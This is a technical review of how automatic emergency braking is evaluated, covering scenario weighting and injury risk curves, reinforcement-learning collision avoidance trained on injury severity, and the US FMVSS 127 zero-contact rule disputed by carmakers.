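Both figures count only avoided collisions, so the difference between them comes entirely from the weights and not from slower impacts. The avoided scenarios make up 81.7% of the total weight, so on average each was about seven times as common in real life as a scenario that still ended in a collision. Crashes with slight injuries make up 66% to 74% of real crashes and are probably slower and easier to avoid. The unweighted 39% is a poor measure of AEB, since adding more rare, fast scenarios would lower it without any change to the system.

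Leo and colleagues estimated injuries separately, using human body models to simulate a sample of the remaining collisions. AEB lowered the risk of concussion at AIS 4 or above by about 20% for both the average man and the average woman. Men had a higher risk of skull fractures, and women had a higher risk of fractures near the hip. A curve based only on speed would not show this difference.

They ran 50 of these slow simulations for each combination of sex and braking system, and used a statistical model to predict the results of the rest. In a check against 200 simulations, the model's average error in overall injury risk was smallest when it was fitted to 25 simulations, and grew considerably when it was fitted to more than 50. More data should not make a model worse, so some of its apparent accuracy at 50 may be luck.

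At Toyota, Goto, Takeuchi and colleagues, in *Development of Simulation-Based Method for Benefit Estimation of Automatic Emergency Braking*, studied nine common types of fatal crash in Japan, with 17,000 runs of each. They report that safety systems reduced collisions by 59% and fatal cases by about 82%. But the two figures cover different scenarios:

| Scenarios | Collisions, without and with the system | Reduction | Fatal cases, without and with the system | Reduction |
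| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Someone crosses ahead; the baseline driver brakes | 15,031 and 7,107 | 53% | 387 and 76 | 80% |
| The car turns; the baseline driver does not react | 68,000 and 12,923 | 81% | 28 and 0 | 100% |
| The car drifts out of its lane; the system only warns | 34,000 and 28,000 | 18% | Not estimated | – |
| All | 117,031 and 48,030 | 59% | 415 and 76 | 82% |

Excluding the lane-departure runs, which do not involve AEB, collisions fell by 76%. Most of the avoided collisions were in the turning scenarios, where Goto and colleagues assumed that the baseline driver never noticed the other person and always hit them. These collisions were at low speed and seldom fatal. The crossing scenarios have a stronger baseline, a driver who brakes after a delay of 0.2 to 5.1 seconds. In those scenarios, collisions fell by 53% and fatal cases by 80%, a much wider gap.

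Every scenario has the same number of runs, however common it is on Japanese roads. Weighting each scenario by its share of all fatal crashes in Japan reduced the estimated benefit to about 30% for collisions and 52% for fatal injuries. These lower figures also assume no benefit in crashes outside the nine scenarios, which make up about a fifth of the total.

Goto and colleagues simulated 1,275 impacts with a human body model and trained a neural network to predict the Head Injury Criterion in the remaining impacts. They counted every collision with a value above 700 as fatal. This threshold is low, since a value of 700 gives well under a 50% chance of even a moderate injury on the head-injury curves in Lübbe's thesis. They therefore probably overcount deaths from head injuries, although they leave out deaths from other injuries and from hitting the ground.

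### Sensors, people and injury curves

In Goto and colleagues' simulation, the sensor detects a person as soon as they enter its field of view, and the brakes respond without delay. The weather is always sunny and the road is always dry. Real systems do worse, as the American track tests showed. In those tests, all in daylight, the three production cars avoided an adult dummy in 80% of runs when it crossed the road at walking pace, but in only 34% when it crossed at a jogging pace of 4.9 mph (8 km/h). In some runs AEB never activated, and the car hit the dummy at full speed.

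If the system fails completely in a share f of emergencies, and these are no more dangerous than the rest, then

actual benefit = (1 − f) × benefit with perfect sensors

If the system fails in 20% of emergencies, a simulated benefit of 80% falls to 64%. The loss is greater if failures occur mostly in the most dangerous emergencies, such as those on fast, unlit roads. A more realistic simulation can include failures and delays. Scanlon and colleagues simulated sensor noise and gave each part of the Waymo system a delay which that part exceeds only 5% of the time.

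Simulated pedestrians usually keep walking at the same speed, but a real one may stop, run or step back. Some of the baseline collisions would then not have happened, and a simulation that includes them overstates the benefit of AEB. A pedestrian's reaction can also cause a collision that the simulation counts as avoided. Some cars in the American tests missed the dummy only because they slowed enough for it to finish crossing, and a person who froze at the sound of the brakes would still have been in the way.

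Drivers may change their behaviour too. Yanagisawa and colleagues assume that cars with AEB get into as many conflicts with pedestrians as cars without it. If drivers relied on the system and so had 10% more conflicts, an 80% benefit would fall to 78% (1 − 1.1 × 0.2), and a 30% benefit would fall to 23%.

Errors in the injury curve matter less if they affect both sets of runs equally. A curve that doubles the risk at every speed gives the same benefit, because the factor cancels out of the formula, but an error in the steepness of the curve does not cancel. An evaluator also cannot compare benefits for different injury levels, because the same reduction in speed lowers each risk by a different proportion. On the averaged German curves, slowing an impact from 60 to 30 km/h reduces the risk of a MAIS 2+ injury by 42%, a MAIS 3+ injury by 79% and death by 92%.

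The PROSPECT researchers tested how much their curves affected the results by refitting them with a different statistical method. The estimated reduction in deaths rose from 78% to 83%, while the reduction in serious injuries fell from 60% to 58%. Both new estimates lie within the original margins of error (70% to 85% for deaths and 47% to 71% for serious injuries). But both sets of curves were fitted to data from the same German crashes, so this check could not reveal errors in the data.

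### When the software changes the answer

Two teams can simulate the same system in the same scenarios and still get different results. P.E.A.R.S. gave eight teams the same description of an idealised AEB for cyclists and asked them to run the same 102 tests in their own software. The share of collisions avoided ranged across teams from 15% to 56% with the narrowest sensor and from 44% to 74% with the widest.

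Much of the variation came from details that the description left open. Some programs calculated TTC from the distance to the expected point of impact, and others from the distance between the sensor and the nearest part of the cyclist. The programs also differed in how quickly the brakes slowed the car. In one test at 50 km/h, the collision speed ranged from 19.9 to 25.5 km/h. If a cyclist's risk followed the averaged pedestrian curve, the chance of a MAIS 3+ injury would be 5.7% in one program and 8.3% in another. That difference is larger than many improvements to AEB would produce.

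ISO, the international standards body, has addressed this problem in two documents numbered ISO 21934. *Road vehicles* (2021) surveys the available methods. *Road vehicles* (2024) sets out guidelines and requirements intended to make results comparable between studies and simulation tools. P.E.A.R.S. contributed to the first and helped draft the second.

Even when evaluators use comparable software, they still have to choose the baseline and the measure of harm. Wimmer and colleagues advise starting from a precisely worded question. Their example specifies the system (AEB with a warning), the share of cars that have it (100%), the crashes (rear-end collisions between cars approaching urban intersections), the place and year (Europe in 2021), and the measure of safety (the number of crashes avoided).

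## A learned braking and steering system against straight-line braking

In most of the simulations described so far, researchers applied an injury formula to systems engineers had already designed. Researchers can also use the formula to train a system, penalizing it more for a fatal impact than for a light touch. Horia Porav and Paul Newman of the Oxford Robotics Institute tried this early on in *Imminent Collision Mitigation with Reinforcement Learning and Vision* (2019). They trained one system on the number of people in collisions and another on those people's risk of injury, then compared both with a car that only brakes in a straight line.

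### From camera images to controls

The experiment runs in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The system receives the car's speed and a forward view of 64 by 64 pixels, in which each pixel has one of 13 labels, such as road, vehicle or pedestrian. CARLA supplies these labels without error. In a real car, software would have to produce them from an ordinary camera image, and Porav and Newman assume that existing software can do this fast enough.

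They trained three neural networks in turn:

1. The first compresses each view from 4,096 labels to 128 numbers that preserve the type and position of the objects. It learned from 200,000 frames.
2. The second predicts the next 128 numbers from the current ones and the car's controls. It learned from 850 drives of about 15 seconds each, in which CARLA's autopilot drove with random disturbances.
3. The third takes the current and predicted numbers and chooses a steering angle and how hard to brake or accelerate. It can brake at up to 9.8 m/s².

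The third network learns by trial and error, with the help of another network called the critic. For any situation and action, the critic estimates the total reward that will follow. Training moves this estimate towards

reward now + γ × estimated reward from the next moment onwards

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. The control network then shifts its steering and braking towards actions that the critic rates higher. In this experiment the reward is zero until a collision happens, so the critic has to learn which swerves lead to a collision half a second later.

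Choosing an action takes about 100 milliseconds on an ordinary processor and 30 on a graphics chip. CARLA produced 15 frames a second, or one every 67 milliseconds, so only the graphics chip could keep up in real time.

Each training scenario starts between 0.25 and 1.5 seconds before a possible collision. The car travels at 1 to 30 m/s (4 to 108 km/h), crossing pedestrians move at 1 to 5 m/s, and up to ten other cars and ten other pedestrians are nearby. Half of the scenarios include a pedestrian on a collision course with the car, and half include another vehicle on one. If the simulator chooses these two conflicts independently, a quarter of the scenarios contain no planned conflict.

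The baseline brakes in a straight line and never steers. Porav and Newman ran all three systems through an identical set of test scenarios.

### Two rewards

The first reward counts people:

count reward = −(pedestrians hit + car occupants involved in a collision)

The second adds up their risks:

severity reward = −(sum of the pedestrians' risks + sum of the occupants' risks)

The pedestrian risk comes from Rosén and Sander's formula and the occupant risk from Joksch's rule.

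The count reward subtracts 1 for hitting a pedestrian at any speed. The severity reward subtracts 0.18 at 60 km/h and 0.006 at 20 km/h. If a collision is certain, slowing down first does not improve the count reward. A system trained on the count reward may still learn to brake, because braking prevents some collisions and the system cannot always predict which ones.

The two rewards can also rank collisions differently. In the earlier example, the car either hits a pedestrian at 50 km/h or swerves into another car, with a delta-v of 40 km/h for both drivers. The count reward is higher for hitting the pedestrian (−1, against −2 for swerving), but the severity reward is higher for swerving (−0.030, against −0.083 for hitting the pedestrian).

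The severity reward gives equal weight to a pedestrian's risk and an occupant's risk. Porav and Newman consider it an advantage that no one has to choose weights, but equal weighting is itself a choice. Neither reward penalizes leaving the lane or braking when there is no danger.

After training, they scored all three systems with the same two injury formulas. The two learned systems differ only in their reward, so comparing them shows what training on severity adds.

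### What the tables show

The table shows the average risk, in per cent, for each group of test runs. Porav and Newman label this risk the probability of severe injury.

| TTC and starting speed | Pedestrian, braking only | Pedestrian, count-trained | Pedestrian, severity-trained | Occupant, braking only | Occupant, count-trained | Occupant, severity-trained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
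| 0.5 s, 10 m/s | 0.886 | 0.168 | 0.054 | 0 | 0.001 | 0 |
| 0.5 s, 20 m/s | 5.40 | 2.462 | 1.087 | 0.372 | 0.467 | 0.001 |
| 0.5 s, 30 m/s | 6.08 | 2.860 | 3.487 | 0.829 | 0.579 | 0.663 |
| 0.75 s, 10 m/s | 0.263 | 0 | 0 | 0.008 | 0.001 | 0 |
| 0.75 s, 20 m/s | 0.360 | 0.189 | 0.172 | 0.603 | 0.754 | 0.124 |
| 0.75 s, 30 m/s | 1.650 | 1.799 | 1.633 | 1.240 | 0.495 | 0 |
| 1.0 s, 10 m/s | 0.015 | 0 | 0 | 0.006 | 0 | 0 |
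| 1.0 s, 20 m/s | 0.064 | 0 | 0 | 0.042 | 0.052 | 0.016 |
| 1.0 s, 30 m/s | 0.828 | 0 | 0 | 0.015 | 0.001 | 0 |
| 1.5 s, 10 m/s | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.001 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 s, 20 m/s | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.002 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 s, 30 m/s | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.245 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean of the 12 rows | 1.30 | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.07 |

At 0.5 seconds and 20 m/s, count training cut the pedestrian's risk by 54% compared with straight-line braking, and severity training cut it by 80%. Averaged over all 12 rows, the reductions were 52% and 59%. Count training therefore provided most of the benefit for pedestrians, even though it did not use injury severity.

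Training on severity rather than counts lowered mean risk by 66% for the car's occupants but only 14% for pedestrians. The pedestrian reduction depends on one set of runs, at 0.5 seconds and 20 m/s. Without those runs, mean pedestrian risk is slightly higher for the severity-trained system than for the count-trained one (0.49% against 0.46%).

The system trained with the count reward sometimes produced higher risk than straight-line braking. At 20 m/s, it raised occupant risk by about a quarter at 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0 seconds, for example from 0.372% to 0.467%. A likely reason is that the count reward penalizes a glancing contact with another car as much as a head-on crash. The system also raised pedestrian risk at 30 m/s and 0.75 seconds, from 1.650% to 1.799%.

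The severity-trained system did worse than the count-trained one at 0.5 seconds and 30 m/s for both pedestrians (3.49% against 2.86%) and occupants (0.66% against 0.58%), so this cannot be a trade-off between the two groups. The severity-trained system was optimising the quantity in the table and could have scored at least as well by behaving like the other system in these runs, so its training must have fallen short there. Porav and Newman report one trained system for each reward, with no repeats or margins of error. Reinforcement learning often gives noticeably different results when researchers repeat the training with new random numbers, so some of the smaller differences in the table may be chance.

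The comparison with the baseline also doesn't separate the effect of learning from the effect of steering, because the learned systems can steer and the baseline cannot. Adding a simple rule that brakes and swerves towards the emptier side to the comparison would have shown how much of the benefit depends on learning.

The same problem affects a second comparison, with a learned system by Chae and colleagues (2017) that only brakes. At a TTC of 0.9 seconds, the severity-trained system hit pedestrians in 1.4% of runs, and the braking system hit them in 61.3%. At 1.1 seconds, the rates were 0% and 18.9%. Chae and colleagues used a different simulation, so the rates come from different scenarios. Their reward already included a collision penalty that depended on the car's speed, so training on severity is older than the Oxford experiment.

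### Do the risks fit the physics?

The baseline is simple enough to check by hand. The table below uses the braking formula from the first section with a deceleration of 9.8 m/s² and a TTC of 0.5 seconds, then applies Rosén and Sander's formula to the resulting collision speed.

| Starting speed | Distance to the pedestrian | Collision speed after full braking | Calculated risk | Published average |
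| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 m/s (36 km/h) | 5 m | 5 km/h | 0.2% | 0.89% |
| 20 m/s (72 km/h) | 10 m | 51 km/h | 9.3% | 5.40% |
| 30 m/s (108 km/h) | 15 m | 89 km/h | 75% | 6.08% |

The published risk at 10 m/s is too high. A braking delay of about 0.2 seconds would explain this, but would also make the other two impacts faster and widen the gap in the last row. A risk of 6.08% corresponds to a collision at 46 km/h, about half the impact speed of a fully braked car.

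The averages probably include many runs in which the car hit no pedestrian. The formula gives a risk of at least 0.1% for any contact, so every nonzero average below 0.1% must include such runs. The severity-trained system hit a pedestrian in 21.8% of its runs at 0.5 seconds. A car swerving at 6 m/s² moves 0.75 metres sideways in that time, less than half its width, so many of those runs probably had no pedestrian squarely in front of the car.

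Even so, runs without contact do not explain the figures well. If half of the test runs had no pedestrian on a collision course, as in training, the average at 30 m/s would be about 37%. To reach the published averages, the baseline car would have to hit someone in 58% of runs at 20 m/s but only 8% at 30 m/s. At 30 m/s, braking gives the pedestrian little extra time to get clear, because it delays the car by only about 0.05 seconds. Someone running at 5 m/s covers 25 centimetres in that time.

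Porav and Newman do not explain the low averages or state how many runs each average covers. They show the baseline's collision rate only indirectly, through colour charts of how much the learned systems reduced it. A reader cannot use the 6.08% as the risk in an emergency of this kind. The ratios between the three systems are more trustworthy, because adding the same harmless runs to all three would lower every average by the same proportion. If something else went wrong in the fastest runs, such as the simulated car not reaching 30 m/s, the ratios for those runs could also be wrong.

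The mean of the 12 rows does not estimate real-world benefit either, because it does not weight the emergencies by how common they are. Braking that starts half a second before impact is often too late to prevent the collision. *ReactBench-AD* (2026), a benchmark for driving models, inserts obstacles into driving scenes. With the obstacle half a second ahead, braking at up to 8 m/s² could not prevent the collision in 22% of the scenes in one set and 28% in another. At longer distances, it always could.

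### What the severity reward leaves out

Both injury formulas predict death, but the tables label the result severe injury, so the figures greatly understate the risk of serious injury. A car trained to minimize deaths may also learn to favor different collisions from one trained to minimize serious injuries, for the same reason that Systems C and D ranked differently by deaths and by MAIS 3+ injuries. Porav and Newman invite readers to substitute other formulas, but a learned system would then need retraining.

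They recorded whether the car left its lane and whether it hit a fixed object such as a pole, but published neither result. The injury averages include people the car hit after swerving, because the scenes contain other traffic and pedestrians, but the averages do not show how often the car crossed into an oncoming lane or onto a pavement that was empty at the time.

Nobody else in the simulation brakes or changes direction to avoid the collision. This removes some ways the collision could be avoided, but it also makes other people's movements easy to predict. A system trained under these conditions could learn to steer behind a crossing pedestrian, which works only if the pedestrian keeps walking.

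Joksch's rule also gives the same result for every impact with the same delta-v, but a swerve can change both the direction of the impact and the position of the people inside. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Research on Driver Active and Passive Safety During Automatic Emergency Steering*, simulated a driver's body during automatic swerves followed by crashes. The swerves moved the driver noticeably sideways, slightly more at higher speeds. Injuries to the head, neck and chest were worst in angled impacts and in impacts on the driver's side. Seat belts and airbags protect people best in a normal sitting position, and according to *Responses of Vehicular Occupants During Emergency Braking and Aggressive Lane-Change Maneuvers*, emergency braking can also move people out of that position.

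Steering may also affect a pedestrian's injuries. In simulations that Lindgren and colleagues review, evasive steering produced larger sideways forces on the head. A formula based only on collision speed does not account for these forces.

### Agents, human drivers and a simple AEB at an intersection

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Unexpected Collision Avoidance Driving Strategy Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used the same learning method to train cars for another emergency. The car sets off at a green light, and another vehicle runs the red light at 60 km/h, either crossing straight from the left or right or turning left across the car's path. The learned system takes control one second before the collision. It uses a laser scanner's measurements of the distance to surrounding objects in 36 directions to choose a speed and a steering angle.

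The researchers trained two versions, which they call agents. One receives only a penalty, equal to the estimated injury to its own driver in any crash. The other receives the same penalty plus a reward for getting closer to the far side of the intersection. Neither reward includes injuries to people in the other vehicles.

Kim and colleagues compared the agents with a simple AEB system and with 30 people per scenario in a driving simulator. According to their abstract, the agents avoided collisions at a rate 78.89% higher than the human drivers' and 84.70% higher than AEB's, though it is unclear whether these are percentage points. The agents' average injury score was 8.92% of the human drivers' score and 6.25% of AEB's.

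The AEB system is a very weak baseline. It brakes only when something is within 3 metres of the front of the car, at speeds from 10 to 50 km/h. Braking at 9 m/s², a car can stop in 3 metres from about 26 km/h. A car doing 50 km/h would still be travelling at 42 km/h after that distance.

AEB avoided the vehicle running the red light in most runs, but it scored badly because the car was then stopped in the intersection, where other vehicles hit it, for example from behind. The other vehicles obey the signals and drive straight on. If they do not also brake for a stopped car, the simulation exaggerates the danger of stopping, as the AlpaSim traffic seems to.

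The human drivers faced a harder task than the agents. Each driver had ten minutes to get used to the simulator and no warning of the emergency, whereas the agents had been trained for one in every run. The result supports the claim that a prepared machine reacts better than a surprised person, but not that the agents would drive better in ordinary traffic.

The study also says less about training on severity than its reward suggests. Kim and colleagues estimate the Injury Severity Score (ISS), a hospital scale built from a patient's worst AIS injuries, as

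ISS = e^(2.011 × 10⁻⁷ × ½M × delta-v² + α)

where M is the car's mass, fixed at 1,500 kg, and α depends on which part of the car takes the most damage. They do not give the unit of delta-v. If it is metres per second, halving delta-v from 40 to 20 km/h lowers the score by 1.4%. If it is km/h, the score falls by 17%. Under Joksch's rule, the same change lowers the risk of death by 94%.

The injury formula rises so little with crash speed that the reward works much like a fixed penalty for any collision. The agents' low average injury score therefore mostly reflects how many collisions they avoided. No agent was trained with a penalty based on collisions alone, so the study cannot isolate the effect of the injury score. It can only show the effect of rewarding progress. The agent with that reward did slightly better because it drove out of the intersection after the first near miss, while the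 other often stayed and had a second collision.

### Training on risk before a collision

The Oxford rewards are nonzero only when someone is hit. In *Learning to Drive Ethically*, Li and Okhrin (2025) train a system that receives a penalty for danger even if no collision follows. Each road user's risk is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do, as in the ethical planner by Geisslinger and colleagues. The penalty combines three of that planner's four principles, leaving out responsibility for the danger.

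They also keep this cost separate from the ordinary driving reward. During training, the system maximises

driving reward − λ × (expected risk cost − permitted limit)

and λ rises as long as the cost exceeds the limit. A careless system therefore faces a growing penalty until it becomes careful enough, and the researcher chooses a tolerable level of risk instead of a price for it. Most moments of driving are safe, so the cost is usually close to zero and hard to learn from. Li and Okhrin deal with this by replaying rare, dangerous moments more often.

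The systems were trained on 1,300 recorded scenes from Waymo's public dataset and tested on 75 others. The comparison system has fixed penalties for crashes (10 points for hitting a vehicle and 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist), so it resembles the count-trained system from Oxford. The table shows the average estimated risk in the test scenes.

| Training | Risk to others | Risk to own car |
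| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed crash penalties only | 0.398 | 0.082 |
| Fixed penalties, minus own risk | 0.164 | 0.040 |
| Fixed penalties, minus everyone's risk | 0.158 | 0.045 |
| Fixed penalties, with a limit on own risk | 0.099 | 0.041 |
| Fixed penalties, with a limit on everyone's risk | 0.071 | 0.029 |

The last two rows use the strictest of three limits. Subtracting everyone's risk from the reward lowered the risk to others by 60%, and the version with a limit lowered it by 82%. A system that accounted for only its own risk also protected other people, because it kept further away from them. In one scene, the system with fixed penalties overtook a cyclist closely on a narrow road with heavy oncoming traffic. It hit nobody, so it received no crash penalty. The system with a limit on everyone's risk stayed behind the cyclist.

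The improvement may come more from training on collision probability than from training on harm. A system trained on collision probability alone would also have learned to keep its distance, but Li and Okhrin did not train one. Their main results are estimates of the quantity that the training reduces, not counts of actual collisions or injuries.

The estimates of 0.398 and 0.071 can rank the systems, but they are not true probabilities of injury. The formula gives a collision probability of zero unless the predicted outlines of the car and the other road user overlap. If they do overlap, it gives e^(−D²/2), where D is the distance between their centres relative to the uncertainty of the prediction. A cyclist whose predicted outline clears the car by 5 centimetres therefore adds no risk to the estimate, even though a small prediction error could mean the cyclist is actually in the car's path.

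### Scoring by severity without training on it

Many recent learned systems still use rewards that ignore how hard the car crashes. *Advanced Longitudinal Control and Collision Avoidance for High-Risk Edge Cases* (2025) subtracts a fixed amount, such as 3,000 points, for any crash with the vehicle in front or behind. *Autonomous Vehicle Collision Avoidance With Racing Parameterized Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses no crash penalty, but a collision ends the run, so the car loses the reward it would have earned by driving on.

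*Reinforcement Learning Enhancement Using Vector Semantic Representation and Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) tests a learned AEB system on pedestrians who step out from behind an obstruction. It records how often the car succeeds, collides or stalls over 100 runs per condition, along with stopping distance and needless braking. None of these measures distinguishes a collision at 10 km/h from one at 50 km/h.

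Some evaluations may not report injury severity because the system avoided every test collision. In *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026), a learned system steered a real passenger car around an obstacle on a slippery road. The researchers compared its safety margin with a conventional planner's. The learned system kept the larger margin, and its peak steering angle was 5.0 degrees, compared with 11.3 for the planner.

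Severity can still be useful for scoring systems that were not trained on it. *HABIT* (Ramesh, Azer and Flohr, 2025) tested three existing driving programs in CARLA using recorded human movements, including hesitating at the kerb and crossing unexpectedly, and calculated the risk of a MAIS 3+ injury from the collision speed. The fourth column of the table is the product of the two published figures, assuming that the risk is an average per collision.

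| Program | Collisions per km | MAIS 3+ risk | Expected MAIS 3+ injuries per km | Share of braking that was needless |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| InterFuser | 5.24 | 11.0% | 0.57 | 33% |
| BEVDriver | 7.19 | 12.4% | 0.89 | Not measured |
| TransFuser | 7.43 | 12.9% | 0.96 | 12% |

TransFuser had 42% more collisions than InterFuser. The gap in expected serious injuries was larger, at 67%, because TransFuser's collisions were also somewhat faster. InterFuser did better on both measures. It had no collisions in CARLA's standard test, where pedestrians follow simple scripts, so the choice of scenarios affected its results far more than the choice of measure.

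The injury figures also depend heavily on which injury risk curve is used. Ramesh and colleagues use one from the American study by Yanagisawa and colleagues. It gives risks of 11% to 13% for collisions at only 13 to 16 km/h, while the averaged German curve gives about 4% at those speeds.

A car can also calculate injury severity when it chooses a manoeuvre, instead of learning it through a reward. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Human injury-based safety decision of automated vehicles*, built an injury model from crash data that runs fast enough to guide that choice. When better injury data appear, engineers could replace such a model, whereas they would have to retrain the Oxford system.

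## How official tests score braking, and what road injuries show

Official tests of AEB differ in how they score slow impacts. Under the US standard, a car that touches the dummy at 2 km/h fails, just as it would at 60 km/h. A United Nations regulation and the consumer ratings in Europe and America give some credit if the car slows down before impact. Carmakers have contested the US rule since 2024, and much of the dispute is about how often slow impacts injure people.

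### A standard that permits no contact

The US standard, FMVSS 127, covers new cars, SUVs, pickups and vans with a gross weight rating of up to 10,000 pounds. NHTSA issued it in May 2024 under a 2021 law that ordered the agency to make AEB compulsory. Testers drive the vehicle towards a dummy car at up to 100 km/h, or up to 80 km/h if nobody touches the brake pedal. They also run pedestrian tests by day and in the dark. The vehicle must not touch the dummy in any run, and it must pass two tests for needless braking.

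The standard also requires AEB to work beyond the tested speeds, up to 145 km/h for vehicles ahead. At those higher speeds, the brakes must come on, but the standard sets no minimum speed reduction.

NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* estimates that the rule will save at least 362 lives and mitigate 24,321 nonfatal injuries a year. NHTSA (2024) explains in its reply to the carmakers that it compared the average performance of the vehicles it tested with the best performer in each scenario, which avoided contact. It then used injury curves to convert the difference in impact speed into deaths and injuries, which it could not have estimated from a count of contacts. The agency justifies the rule by expected harm, even though it judges each car by whether it makes contact.

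### Whether cars can pass

In June 2024 the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' trade group, asked NHTSA to reconsider, as did Toyota and Volkswagen. One request was to allow contact at up to 10 km/h. The agency refused in November 2024.

The Alliance argued that the agency's own tests showed the rule was impracticable. Fewer than half of the tested vehicles avoided the dummy car in every run at 64 km/h and above, and only two models did at 72 km/h. In the pedestrian tests, vehicles failed more than a quarter of runs even at 16 km/h, and none passed every run at 65 km/h in the dark.

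NHTSA replied that one vehicle, which cost less than the market average, had passed nearly everything without being designed for the rule. It hit the dummy car only in three of the five tests in which the car ahead brakes, at impact speeds of about 5 km/h or less. The agency also pointed to fast progress in IIHS tests in which vehicles approach a stationary car at 70 km/h. The share that avoided a collision in every run rose from 10% for the 2023 model year to 56% for 2024. US law also lets the agency set standards that force carmakers to improve their technology, even if no existing car meets every requirement.

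Both sides could cite that one vehicle as evidence. It failed, but would have passed every test with an allowance of 10 km/h. Its contacts were slow enough that the car needed only about 10 more centimetres to stop.

The carmakers also wanted a vehicle to pass if it succeeded in most runs, for instance five out of seven. Under a pass/fail rule, a car that avoids contact in 95% of runs and faces 20 different tests has a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of passing all of them at the first attempt. If it needs only five successes out of seven in each test, the chance is 93%. Both figures assume that failures are independent. NHTSA refused this request too. Its older brake standard allows repeated runs because human test drivers vary in how well they press the pedal, whereas in these tests either the AEB or a robot applies the brakes.

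Grip also varies with temperature. The Alliance supplied figures showing that a road surface's coefficient of friction falls from about 0.98 at 2°C to 0.92 at 50°C. A car that brakes from 100 km/h and stops just short of the dummy on the cold surface would need another 2.6 metres on the hot one, and would hit the dummy at 25 km/h. The agency answered that its test conditions limit the temperature, and that carmakers can choose their own safety margin.

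A 10 km/h allowance would not have solved this problem. A car braking at 9 m/s² needs only 43 centimetres to stop from 10 km/h, whatever speed it started from, so the allowance would cover only about a sixth of the variation in the Alliance's example. The Alliance also noted that the moment of braking varied by at least 0.15 seconds in tests of three vehicles at 16 to 40 km/h. At 40 km/h, a car travels 43 centimetres in 0.04 seconds, so the allowance would cover only that much of the variation in timing.

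### What a slow impact does to people

Toyota and Volkswagen pointed out that the standard does not require AEB to work at 10 km/h or below, and argued that NHTSA had therefore accepted impacts at those speeds. NHTSA called this a false equivalence. At low speeds a driver has more time to brake, and automatic braking can be a nuisance in a crowded car park or when a vehicle has to push something. These reasons for exempting low speeds do not apply to a car that has already detected a pedestrian at 50 km/h and started to brake.

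The agency's other argument was about injuries. For a pedestrian hit at 0 to 5 mph (up to 8 km/h), NHTSA puts the chance of a minor injury at 75%, a moderate one at 4%, and a serious or worse one at 1%. In the next speed group, which includes 10 km/h, the risk of death is no longer zero. The 4% risk of moderate injury is far below the 18% that the averaged German curve gives at 5 km/h, because that curve fits poorly at walking pace.

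NHTSA estimates that allowing low-speed contact with pedestrians would each year lead to:

| | Additional cases a year |
| --- | --- |
| Minor injuries | 2,192 |
| Moderate injuries | 31 |
| Serious injuries | 3 |
| Deaths | 1 |

It values the loss at $179.1 million a year, or 4.9% of the rule's benefit to pedestrians. The carmakers could reasonably call the allowance a small concession given that percentage, but NHTSA answered that many entire safety rules produce less than $179.1 million in benefits.

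Nearly all of the additional injuries are minor. The 2,226 nonfatal cases equal about 9% of the nonfatal injuries the rule is meant to mitigate, while the one death equals 0.3% of the lives it is meant to save. With the US quality-of-life weights described earlier, minor injuries make up about 70% of the harm. An evaluator who counted only MAIS 3+ injuries would find four cases a year.

The estimate is rough, and its numbers of more serious cases may be too low. If 2,192 minor injuries represent a 75% risk, about 2,900 people were hit. At risks of 4% and 1%, they would have about 117 moderate injuries and 29 serious or fatal ones, rather than the agency's 31 and 4. The agency appears to have multiplied the prevented injuries at each level by the risk at that level, which leaves out, for example, someone whom AEB saves from a serious injury but who still suffers a moderate one. But the calculation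 may overstate how many avoided collisions would become slow contacts, since cars that are allowed to touch the dummy in the test would still prevent many collisions completely.

The evidence on slow impacts between cars is weaker. NHTSA gives a 0.7% risk of serious injury at a relative speed of 10 mph and 0.4% at 1 mph. The 1 mph figure seems too high, since it is more than half the risk at 10 mph. US drivers had an average of 1.75 million rear-end crashes a year from 2016 to 2019, and a 0.4% risk in each would mean 7,000 serious injuries a year even if all of them happened at 1 mph. The agency concedes that its low-speed data give implausible results and uses them only to show that some benefit would be lost.

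### Whether the rule causes needless braking

The carmakers' main safety argument was that a car designed never to touch the dummy has to brake earlier, when a collision is less certain. The Alliance simulated a pedestrian stepping out from behind an obstruction and found that the car had to respond within 0.35 seconds. A human driver behind it could not react that fast and might run into it. Volkswagen added that the pedestrian may step out of the way on their own, and Toyota said that no system can predict what the driver ahead intends.

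NHTSA called these claims speculative because no petitioner had measured how much needless braking would increase. The agency hadn't measured it either, and its benefit estimate assumes that cars built to the new standard will brake needlessly as often as today's cars do. To justify accepting the risk, NHTSA cited the two tests for needless braking, its power to order recalls, and estimated benefits 17 to 21 times the costs.

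That ratio shows that the rule as a whole would remain worthwhile even with many more rear-end collisions. It does not establish whether zero contact is better than contact at 10 km/h, because the stricter version adds only $179.1 million a year in benefits for pedestrians, plus an unknown amount for people in cars. At the US quality-of-life weight for a minor injury, about 4,200 extra minor injuries a year would cancel the pedestrian gain. Rear-end crashes injured 574,000 people in 2019, so 4,200 more would be an increase of less than 1%.

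An increase of that size seems unlikely to come from the 10 km/h difference alone. To save 43 centimetres, a car at 80 km/h has to brake only 0.02 seconds earlier. The high test speeds matter far more. As the first section showed, a car needs a TTC of v0 ÷ 2a to stop for a stationary obstacle:

| Approach speed | TTC needed to stop | TTC needed to hit at 10 km/h |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 40 km/h | 0.62 s | 0.58 s |
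| 65 km/h | 1.00 s | 0.98 s |
| 80 km/h | 1.23 s | 1.22 s |

To stop from 80 km/h, a car must start full braking at twice the time to collision that is enough at 40 km/h. The carmakers' worry about uncertain predictions is therefore most convincing at high speeds. They asked for lower maximum test speeds, but NHTSA refused because several vehicles had already avoided contact in most of its tests.

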